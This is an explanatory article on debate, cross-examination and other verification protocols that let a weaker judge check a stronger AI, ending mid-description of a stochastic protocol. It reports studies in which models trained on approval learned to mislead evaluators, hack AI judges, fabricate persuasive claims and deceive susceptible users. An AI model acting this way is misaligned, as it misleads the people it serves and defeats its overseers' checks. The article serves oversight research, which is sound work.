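# Debate and verification protocols for AI

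## Why is an AI's claim hard to check, and what would make honesty pay?

Debate and verification protocols are procedures that let a limited judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, check claims from a more capable AI. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models towards answers that score well. School arithmetic is easy to score, but someone scoring a research plan or a change to a large codebase may be unable to tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct. The protocols are a response to this problem. Researchers call its general form, supervising a system on work that its supervisor cannot fully evaluate, *scalable oversight*.

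The *claimant*, or *prover*, makes a claim and defends it. A second AI, the *opponent*, may look for errors in the claimant's case, and the *judge* decides whether the claim stands. Papers on two-party protocols usually call the claimant Alice and the opponent Bob. When there is no opponent, a program or trained model called the *verifier* checks the claim.

### What a reward for approval teaches

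The standard way to train on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. This rewards truth only as far as the people comparing answers can recognise it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compare this to paying an expert according to how good the work looks to a non-expert. On small tasks the persuasive answer is mostly the correct one too, but this becomes less reliable as tasks demand more time and attention than the non-expert has.

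The drift can happen without any intention to deceive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows this for one symptom, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward responses, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement with false beliefs therefore grows if and only if agreeing responses have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. Agreement rises to about 40 percent at β = 1 and about 65 percent at β = 2. A model that almost never agreed before training would hardly change, since this kind of training can only amplify existing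 behaviour.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the worry on human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model chose between two answers to questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. The researchers tried two reward models for the story questions, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on general user preferences from ChatbotArena. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly write a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 computing and engineering students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten.

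Correctness barely moved in any setting. The evaluators' verdicts moved a good deal:

| Setting | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the errors were. The trained story model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators could test but could hardly read. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's cleaner program passed 58.3 percent of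 the benchmark's tests.

It is now unclear how much of this came from RLHF as developers ordinarily practise it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut the stories off very early. For roughly 86 to 88 percent of the questions, the remaining text did not contain the answer, and the reward model received none of the story. The programming task was affected less severely, with about a third of the problem texts cut short. Chandna and colleagues reran the same kind of training with a newer language model, gave both models the full stories, and added prompts for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They reran only the story task with the general reward, and they did not repeat the human study.

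In the version of the critique posted on the LessWrong forum, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that such truncation is common in practice. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people with no time to read it. That is a fair model of some supervisors, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction. Its numbers are best read as measuring what happens when the claimant cannot find the truth and the judge cannot see it, and they are a poor estimate of how far ordinary RLHF misleads people.

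The critics do not dispute the incentive itself, which Carroll had helped demonstrate earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated users' ratings, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest, which makes the fault harder to notice.

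Experiments from 2026 show the same pattern with AI judges and stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the only source of reward. In their baseline, where the judge saw only the question and the solution, accuracy peaked at about 73 percent and then fell while the reward kept rising. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) ran a smaller experiment of this kind on school word problems. Under one judge, the share of held-out answers accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 percent. The accepted errors are mostly fluent. A typical one correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gives the total as 31 instead of 41.

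Rewarding a model only for persuasion can lead it to fabricate claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model play prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and rewarded it only for shifting the belief of a juror, also a model. When the juror started out sceptical, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in belief, so the reward favoured whatever persuaded the juror, whether or not it was true. Some of the fabrications were errors that the prosecutor model could not recognise as false when asked, so a test for deliberate lying would miss them.

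*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience which assistants to trust. Students had a series of conversations with an assistant about reasoning puzzles. Those who learned the right answer after each conversation came to follow a consistently accurate assistant 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent. Experience did not protect students who lacked this feedback. The wrong assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the accurate one 38 percent. This feedback is also missing in the cases that matter for oversight.

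### Checking can be easier than solving

The problem looks tractable because a judge can recognise an answer without being able to find one. Bonato (2018) illustrates this with a sudoku. Solving a hard puzzle can take an hour of false starts, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. A child who couldn't solve the puzzle could still do those 27 small checks.

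Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, makes the distinction precise with classes of problems. *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. *NP* contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a sudoku puzzle, on a grid of any size, has a solution; the filled-in grid is the proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem directly. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question. Being in NP doesn't show that a problem is hard, since NP includes many easy problems, and nobody knows for certain how hard its hardest ones are (letter in American Scientist, 2006).

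*PSPACE* is no smaller, and probably larger. It contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game that must end within a modest number of moves. A computer can try one line of play after another, reusing the same memory each time. But a written proof would have to list a good answer to every possible reply, then to every reply after that, and the list can be astronomically long. No general short proof is known. The original debate proposal, with two competing AIs, and interactive proofs, with a single claimant, are both ways for a judge with little time to decide questions like this.

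Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. One commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* attributes the difficulty to the presence of an adversary, because a verifier has to handle any input, including one designed to defeat it. It also matters who finds the checking easy. All the debating models that Elasky and colleagues tested were better at verifying answers than at producing them, but this made no difference for some of the weaker judges.

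### The condition for honesty to pay

Two guarantees describe how well a checking procedure works. *Completeness* means that the judge accepts a true claim from an honest claimant. *Soundness* means that the judge rejects a false claim with at least a stated probability. A judge could trivially achieve completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything. The sudoku check achieves both perfectly. For trained models, *Prover-verifier games improve* (2024) uses a weaker form of soundness that covers only false solutions from adversaries of the same class of model as the honest prover. Failures of soundness do more damage in training. Elasky and colleagues note that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it, whereas rejecting a right one mostly withholds a reward.

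A short calculation connects these guarantees to the claimant's incentives. It is an illustration, not a published theorem, and it assumes a claimant who cares only about average payoff and chooses between an honest case and a dishonest one. Let c be the chance that the judge accepts an honest claim and p the chance that the judge catches a false one. Acceptance brings a reward w and rejection a loss l. Preparing an honest case costs k_h and preparing a dishonest one costs k_d, in the same units. The average payoffs are then:

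Honest: cw − (1 − c)l − k_h

Dishonest: (1 − p)w − pl − k_d

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms shows that honesty pays when

**(c + p − 1)(w + l) > k_h − k_d**

Take c = 0.95, p = 0.25 and w = l = 1. Before costs, honesty earns 0.90 on average and dishonesty earns 0.50, so the left side is 0.4. Even with a judge who misses three out of four false claims, honesty is the better policy if an honest case costs less than 0.4 more than a fake one. If it costs 0.5 more, dishonesty is the better policy.

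Raising the reward or the penalty helps only when c + p is greater than 1, that is, when the judge accepts honest claims more often than false ones. Otherwise the left side is zero or negative, however large the stakes. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe a judge who believes whatever the AI says. This judge is right most of the time if the AI happens to be truthful, but c = 1 and p = 0, so the AI gains nothing by staying truthful. They therefore measure a protocol by how much better an agent scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. Their measure is related to the condition above but uses a different formula, which compares the logarithms of the judge's probabilities and leaves out the effort of preparing a case.

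The experiments on approval show how the condition fails. In the truncated story task, the model could not find the right answer from the text it had, which makes k_h too high for the condition to hold. A reward model without the story also has little way to tell true from false, which leaves c + p close to 1. Training also changes p, so a catch rate measured before training is a poor guide to the rate afterwards. In one of Wang's runs, the judge at first accepted 80 percent of correct answers and 26.5 percent of wrong ones, which with w = l = 1 puts the left side at 1.07. Late in training, the same judge at the same threshold accepted 86 percent of wrong answers, so the left side could be at most 0.28 even if the judge accepted every correct answer.

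When careful checking takes a lot of effort, the judge also does better to commit in advance to a level of checking that the claimant knows about. If the judge decides afresh each time, a claimant who is always honest gives the judge a reason to stop checking, and faking becomes worthwhile again. Game theorists call the outcome a *Stackelberg equilibrium* when one side commits first, anticipating that the other will respond as well as it can. With c = 0.95, w = l = 1 and an extra effort of 0.3 for honest work, the judge needs to commit to catching just over 20 percent of false claims.

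Adding an opponent makes c and p also depend on Bob's behaviour. The simplest arrangement is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Alice gets 1 and Bob gets −1 if the claim stands, and the reverse if it falls. Bob then has a reason to search for errors, which raises p, and an equally good reason to attack true claims, which can lower c. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for Alice, the best choice whatever Bob does, only if the condition holds against every way Bob might play. If Bob persuades the judge to reject enough true claims to lower c from 0.95 to 0.80, without catching more false ones, the left side of the condition falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

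## How can a debate let a judge settle a question too hard for that judge?

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI, as capable as the first, look for errors. Both AIs see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The game is zero-sum. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as to choose whichever AI said the most useful true thing.

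The two debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at chess and Go. A reward model can replace the human judge in most of the debates, as in RLHF. The debates are needed only for training. Afterwards the model can just give its opening answer, because training has favoured answers that survive attack.

### One line of argument in place of the whole tree

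Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's answer and then of Alaska after Alice's objection, so the judge's confidence is a poor guide to when to stop. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

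The table lists a few other objections Alice could have raised, adapted from a larger tree in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). The verdicts on Bob's replies are invented.

| Alice's objection to Bali | Bob's possible reply | Does the reply hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The passport won't arrive in time | Expedited service takes two weeks | Yes |
| Bali is too hot | It is not always that hot | No |
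| | You prefer heat to cold | Yes |
| You hate jet lag | Medication helps | No, it has failed before |
| | The trip is long enough to adjust | Yes |

Bali wins because Bob has a good reply to every objection. A judge working alone would have to check the whole table to establish this, but in the debate the judge hears only one objection and one reply. If some objection had no good answer, a skilled Alice would have raised it, so her choice of the passport objection is evidence that the others were no better. The amount of work the judge avoids grows quickly with the length of the debate. With ten possible statements at each turn, there are a million possible six-turn debates, and the judge follows only one.

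The rules have to protect this shortcut. If Alice drops Alaska and switches to Hawaii after hearing about Bali, Bob should win, since Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debater also loses if the opponent refutes any one of its statements, however good the rest were. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find this unnatural and will still believe a speaker who made one moving point and one misleading one. The shortcut also depends on the debaters' skill. If Alice overlooks the one fatal objection to a bad answer, the answer stands and the judge has no sign that anything went wrong.

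### What perfect debaters could settle

To make the argument precise, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a polynomial-time algorithm H and give the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge working alone can decide the problems in P. If Alice supplies a proof x, the judge can decide those in NP. If Bob then replies with y, the judge can decide questions of the form "is there an x such that H accepts for every y?" Each further statement adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀).

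A short formula shows how the game works. Let x, y and z each be 0 or 1, and let Alice defend the claim

**∃x ∀y ∃z: (x = 1 or y = 1) and y ≠ z**

Alice chooses the values marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀, in the order written. Alice sets x = 1, which satisfies the first condition. Bob sets y to either value, and Alice sets z to the other. The judge substitutes the three values and checks that both conditions hold. If Alice had opened with x = 0, Bob would have won with y = 0. If the order were ∃x ∃z ∀y, Alice would have to choose z before seeing y. The claim would then be false, and Bob would win by setting y equal to z.

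If Alice and Bob take turns choosing values for a hundred variables, a written proof would have to give Alice's reply to each of Bob's 2^50 (about a thousand trillion) possible sequences of choices. In the debate, the judge checks only one list of a hundred values. Whichever player is right about the claim, Alice if it is true or Bob if it is false, has a strategy that wins whatever the other does.

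By a standard result, every problem in PSPACE translates into a formula of this kind whose number of variables is polynomial in the problem's size. This directly implies the theorem of Irving and colleagues that, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer through a polynomially long debate if both sides play perfectly.

A short debate can cover an enormous computation. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six. Bob asks for the count in each half. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Alice correctly says there are four primes below 8, and incorrectly says there are three from 8 to 15. Bob picks the second half, Alice splits it again, and after four splits they are arguing about a single number. If that number is 15, which Alice has counted as prime, the judge notes that 15 is 3 × 5, and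 Bob wins. For the primes below 2^400, the same procedure takes 400 splits, and the judge checks the sums and tests one number for primality. This is *decomposition*, splitting a claim into subclaims that together settle it, with the opponent choosing which subclaim to examine.

The same halving settles disputes about long simulations. Alice states the situation at the midpoint, Bob picks the half that contains the error, and they repeat this until the dispute is about a single step. The method fails when the simulation involves chance, because Alice can choose random events that are each plausible but almost impossible in combination.

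In the condition for honesty to be the better strategy, perfect play makes both c and p equal to 1. Honesty is then better whenever the stakes, w + l, exceed the extra effort of preparing an honest case. The theorem leaves out this effort, which can be enormous. An honest Alice would need about 2^200 steps to count the primes below 2^400 using the fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cite, far more than any computer could perform. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) therefore requires the honest debater's work to be feasible too. The judge has much less work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that the amount the judge reads need grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

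The theorem depends on perfect play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains that the judge can trust the result of a debate if the debaters are known to play perfectly, but that this is different from being able to verify it. If Alice wins one game over a formula, the formula may still be false, because Bob may have blundered. One commenter on that post argues that if real machines cannot solve problems outside P, they cannot play these perfect strategies either, so a safety argument about perfect play does not apply to them. Another replies that knowing what a method would do at its best still helps, and adds that complexity classes describe people poorly, since people can solve small NP-hard puzzles but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) instead identifies the missing piece as whether models can learn to play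 well. Irving and colleagues themselves call the theorem an analogy, but it does establish that, in principle, a judge's limited time need not limit the system to questions the judge could check alone.

### A judge who sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues tried the game on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because language models in 2018 could not yet debate usefully. The judge was a neural network trained to name a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. The debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing non-black pixels, which they could choose misleadingly but could not fake. Both debaters used a search procedure rather than a trained model, trying 10,000 continuations per move against the judge itself to approximate perfect play.

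In the main version, both debaters declared their digits at the start, and the judge then picked the winner by rating which of the two digits was more likely. The researchers tested each image with all nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. In a version that was harder for the honest debater, the liar declared no digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

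| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest wins, no declaration | Honest wins, digits declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Declaring the digit matters so much because the liar can no longer change the claim to fit the pixels already revealed. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, explains the overall gain with the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules did not let an honest debater reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have had a white one.

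However, the experiment compared debate with random pixels. It had no condition in which a single AI chose the pixels without an opponent, so we can't use it to separate the effect of the contest from the effect of having someone informed choose the evidence.

OpenAI staff also played an informal version in which the debaters could say anything about a hidden photograph but reveal only one pixel each. Alice, honestly arguing for a cat, might point to its green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, has to call the green patch a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would continue above or below it. Each lie commits Bob to further claims until the dispute is about a single pixel. The honest side tended to win, even though the players usually limited the judge's questions to give the liar a fairer chance.

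### Leaving the subquestions to a person

In debate, an AI opponent decides which part of a claim deserves attention, while in *iterated amplification* a person does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person who cannot answer a hard question but can break it into easier ones. The person sends each subquestion to a copy of the model and combines the replies. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more helpful in the next round. At first the model answers at random and the person does all the work. Later it can answer simple questions, then questions that break down into those, and so on. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

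Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments didn't test whether people can split real problems.

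*Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues describe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), applies the same idea to evaluation. A person training a model to write fantasy novels would have to read and assess every draft. Models trained earlier could help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and assessing the prose, all of which are simpler than writing a novel. The novel-writing model may then help evaluate a harder task. If the person's list of aspects to assess omits one, training may push that aspect in any direction, so Leike and colleagues suggest having another agent look for omissions. They leave open whether mistakes grow from one generation of assistants to the next.

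Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification. Debate corresponds to a description of PSPACE as games of polynomial length, and amplification to a description of it as recursion of polynomial depth. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* later showed that idealised amplification and recursive reward modelling can solve at least the problems in EXP, which are those solvable in exponential time. These results are lower bounds for perfectly trained models, so they are little help in choosing between the methods.

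The more useful difference between amplification and debate is what each requires of the person. A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that amplification needs someone who can find a good decomposition, while debate needs someone who can check one and debaters strong enough to find it. For example, suppose a judge who can reliably compare any two holiday destinations has to find the best of a thousand. A debate needs two statements, because Bob can name a better place whenever Alice's is not the best. Amplification needs about ten levels of subquestions to find the best by comparing places in pairs.

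### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

Everything so far depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical question. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* gives one version of the claim, in which every bad argument, including every bad rebuttal, has a rebuttal that convinces the judge. But good arguments may also have convincing rebuttals, in which case the last speaker wins and honesty has no advantage.

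The judge must also be able to check something in the debate. Debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever shows the coin. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves more generally that if making a statement carries no penalty and the judge cannot check it, a zero-sum debate guarantees the judge no better result than ignoring the debate would.

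*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows that checkable statements don't guarantee that the truth wins either. In its *feature debate*, the world is a list of features and the question concerns some function of them. The debaters give their answers, then each reveals N features truthfully, because the judge is assumed to catch any lie. The judge knows the probability of every possible world and updates correctly on each feature, but doesn't account for the debaters having chosen which features to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

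If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on no more than N, the honest debater wins by revealing all of them. If the answer depends on even one more, the judge's error can be as large as possible. Suppose the question is whether ten independent features are all "yes". Each had an even chance of being "yes" or "no", and all ten are in fact "yes". With five turns, the honest debater can reveal only five of them, while the liar reveals irrelevant features. The judge then puts the chance that the other five are all "yes" at 1 in 32 and sides with the liar, even though everything the debaters revealed was true.

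Questions about whether the number of "yes" features is odd or even cause a different problem, because any unrevealed feature can reverse the answer. A judge who expects most features to be "no" will be confident after every statement and change sides with each new "yes". A liar can also stall by revealing apparent problems that each take the honest debater one or more turns to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

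These failures arise because the debaters can only reveal single features, and they can occur even when the judge isn't gullible. In the original game, Alice could claim that all ten features are "yes", and Bob would have to name an exception for the judge to check. The odd-or-even question could be settled by the same repeated halving as the prime count, with six splits for 64 features. Kovařík and Carey themselves think that such high-level claims, and rules that hold debaters to them, are critical to debate's success. This remedy assumes that Bob can find the exception, which debaters with limited computation may be unable to do.

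Kovařík and Carey also find cases where revealing only some of the features works well. If the features are independent evidence, like replies from unrelated survey respondents, their strengths add up on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p). Each debater plays its strongest evidence first, so the judge can tell how much the unrevealed evidence could matter. Suppose twenty features matter, the debaters have revealed ten, and neither debater's last one had a strength above 0.1. The remaining ten can then shift the log-odds by at most 1, which would move a belief of 50 percent to 73 percent. They prove another bound for questions in which each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before. If each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square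 root of N rounded down. After sixteen rounds, the error is at most a sixteenth of L.

A judge can also use the fact that the truth often has more evidence on its side. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who asks two economists for four historical cases each on whether higher minimum wages go with higher productivity. One side has 32 genuine cases to draw on and the other has 8, so both can supply four. Under one of the paper's rules, the politician announces a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases and favours the economist who submits the higher-ranked set. The better-supported side can choose among 35,960 sets and the other among 70, so the better-supported side wins about 99.8 percent of the time. But the side with more evidence isn't always right. If one of the ten steps in a proof is wrong, the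 proof fails even though its defender can point to nine sound steps.

Human judges also have biases. For example, they may accept weak arguments for what they already believe. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests, only as an intuition, that debate may correct a judge's biases if the judge is above some threshold of ability and amplify them otherwise.

Kovařík and Carey propose swapping the order of the speakers and distrusting the debate if the result changes much. The image experiment fits this test, since order mattered more in the version where honesty did worse. With four pixels and no declared digits, the honest side won 51.0 percent of games when it moved first and 68.4 percent when it moved second. With declared digits, it won 83.8 and 86.7 percent, respectively. The test misses some failures, such as the question about ten features, where the judge reaches the same wrong verdict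 whoever speaks first.

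## How little does the judge need to read?

In the original proposal, the judge reads the whole debate. *Cross-examination*, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020, removes most of that reading. Alice writes out every step of a computation or argument, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

### One gate out of a million

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits (zeros or ones) into one. Suppose three people vote 1 for yes or 0 for no, and their votes are x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0. Alice falsely claims that the majority voted yes. A circuit of four gates computes the majority, and Alice has to write down an output for each gate.

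| Gate | Rule | Correct value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x₁ or x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | gate 2 and x₃ | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (the result) | gate 1 or gate 3 | 0 | 1 |

Bob points to gate 3, which takes two bits because there are four gates. The judge reads those two bits, Alice's value for gate 3, and the gate's two inputs, for a total of five bits. Alice loses because "1 and 0" is 0, so her value is wrong. If she had put the false value at gate 1 instead, Bob would have pointed there. If she had followed every rule, her result would have been 0, and Bob would have pointed to the result itself. When the majority did vote yes, an honest Alice's values all follow the rules, and Bob has nothing to point to.

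The same procedure works for a circuit of any size s, and the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million gates that is 23 bits, with 20 for Bob's pointer and three for the evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a question as the smallest number of bits that is always enough for the judge. It includes the bits the judge reads from both the input and the debate, but doesn't measure how much the debaters write.

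They also give a protocol in which nobody writes down every gate. Starting from the result, Alice and Bob take turns choosing which input of the current gate to follow, until they reach a single bit of the original input for the judge to check. The judge reads the whole path, which contains at most one bit more than the circuit's depth (the length of its longest chain of gates). If a circuit has a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge may have to read 1,001 bits instead of 23.

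### Why the judge can't read much less

A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 different positions across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so ℓ must be greater than log₂ n. For example, to decide whether a million bits contain an odd number of ones, the judge must read at least 20 bits. A circuit of just under a million two-input gates can compute the answer, so 23 bits are enough.

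Letting the judge read positions at random hardly helps. For every bit that matters, there are two inputs that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a single debate that could occur on either input, with the honest side playing correctly in both cases. A judge who doesn't read that bit gives the same verdict on both inputs, so one of the verdicts is wrong. Therefore, even a judge who may err a third of the time must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

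Their main theorem is that a judge who reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log n, can decide exactly the questions in the class *PSPACE/poly*. This class extends PSPACE by letting the computation use a helper text of polynomial length, which can depend on the length of the input but not on its content.

One half of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge's computation. By the PSPACE theorem, a polynomial-time judge can decide these questions after a polynomially long debate. Alice also writes out that judge's computation, and Bob points to one gate in it. If the computation takes n^k gates, the new judge reads only k log₂ n + 3 bits. Applying this step again to the new judge does not help.

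The other half uses the fact that a judge who reads a·log₂ n bits can reach fewer than n^a positions. The debaters can therefore leave out any round that the judge could never look at. The judge's instructions then fit in a polynomial-size table, which serves as the helper text.

The number of bits the judge must read depends on the complexity of the question. For a million-bit input, the minimum is around 20 bits, though the paper's conclusion gives this figure for questions of any complexity. If the original judge's computation takes n³ gates, the protocol needs 63 bits, and a larger power of n would raise this further. These numbers are still tiny compared with the length of the input.

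### What a higher minimum would prove about circuits

If a circuit with s gates can answer a question, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits to decide it. So if the judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits, which equals log₂(8n) + 3, any circuit that answers the question must have at least 8n gates.

This would have been a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026. Almost every yes-or-no function needs a circuit of exponential size, but the best proven minimum for specific problems in NP was about 5n gates. The record was lower for circuits that may use any kind of two-input gate. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives it as 3.1n, or 3.5n according to a recent preprint.

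On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a paper on matrix multiplication, written by one of its models, that contains a much stronger bound. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains that the paper's argument includes an intermediate result that a circuit needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a, to tell whether a list contains a repeated item. The paper's computer-checked proof does not fully cover this result. For large enough inputs, the bound exceeds any fixed multiple of n, including 8n. If it holds, proving that the judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits would no longer set a record for circuits. A record would require a minimum above log₂ n + a·log₂ log₂ n + 3. OpenAI's bound doesn't establish a higher minimum for the judge, since a question that needs a large circuit may still have a debate that is quick to check.

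Or Zamir, one of the researchers who noticed the step, suggested that it might raise the chance of settling whether P equals NP from 1 percent to 5 percent, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). This argument cannot settle the question by bounding how much the judge reads. Separating P from NP through circuits would require a lower bound on circuit size larger than every polynomial. For each problem in NP, the judge needs to read at most some constant multiple of log n bits, so the argument can give only a polynomial lower bound on the size of that problem's circuits.

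### Debaters with limited computing power

All these results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* drops that assumption for the honest debater. A debate is *doubly efficient* if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The honest debater must still win with probability above one half against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

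Many steps in real work are matters of opinion, such as whether a study has a serious flaw, so the model also includes a *human-judgement oracle* that stands in for people on these steps. It answers yes or no, but nobody can inspect how it reaches its answers. The debaters predict those answers from what they have learned about people. When the judge consults the oracle, real people answer, so only the judge's questions use up human time. Having two debaters matters here because the main theorems about what a single claimant can prove no longer hold once a computation includes such an oracle.

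In the deterministic version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. The protocol for a computation of T steps is:

1. Alice carries out the computation and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob carries out the same computation and compares. At the first difference, all the earlier results are correct, so the step itself must be wrong. Bob names it and the earlier results that it uses.
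3. The judge reads those results and repeats the step, asking a person if the step calls for judgement.

If solving the problem takes T steps, each debater does about T log T work, which is only a little more. The human judge answers the same number of questions however long the computation is. For example, every passage of a long law or contract may matter, because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but with this protocol a person would read only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

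Alice can also propose the plan that the computation checks. If she is asked whether caffeine helps students learn, she might write a plan for reviewing the research and a justification for each part of it. The computation then checks the justification and carries out the plan. However, the limit on her work does not include the effort of finding a good plan.

The debate also continues after training, whereas Irving and colleagues needed it only during training. Alice answers and Bob looks for a flaw, without any person taking part. The user trusts the answer if Bob finds no flaw.

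### When people disagree about a step

People often give different answers to the same question. The stochastic version therefore treats each answer as random, like the reply of a person picked at random from a population. Alice claims that the computation would end in "yes" with a probability of at least two thirds, and Bob disputes this. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the result is "yes", given the earlier results.
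2. A separate copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. Alice adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. If what remains is no greater than her stated probability, the result is "yes".
3. Bob accepts the step or stops the debate to dispute it.

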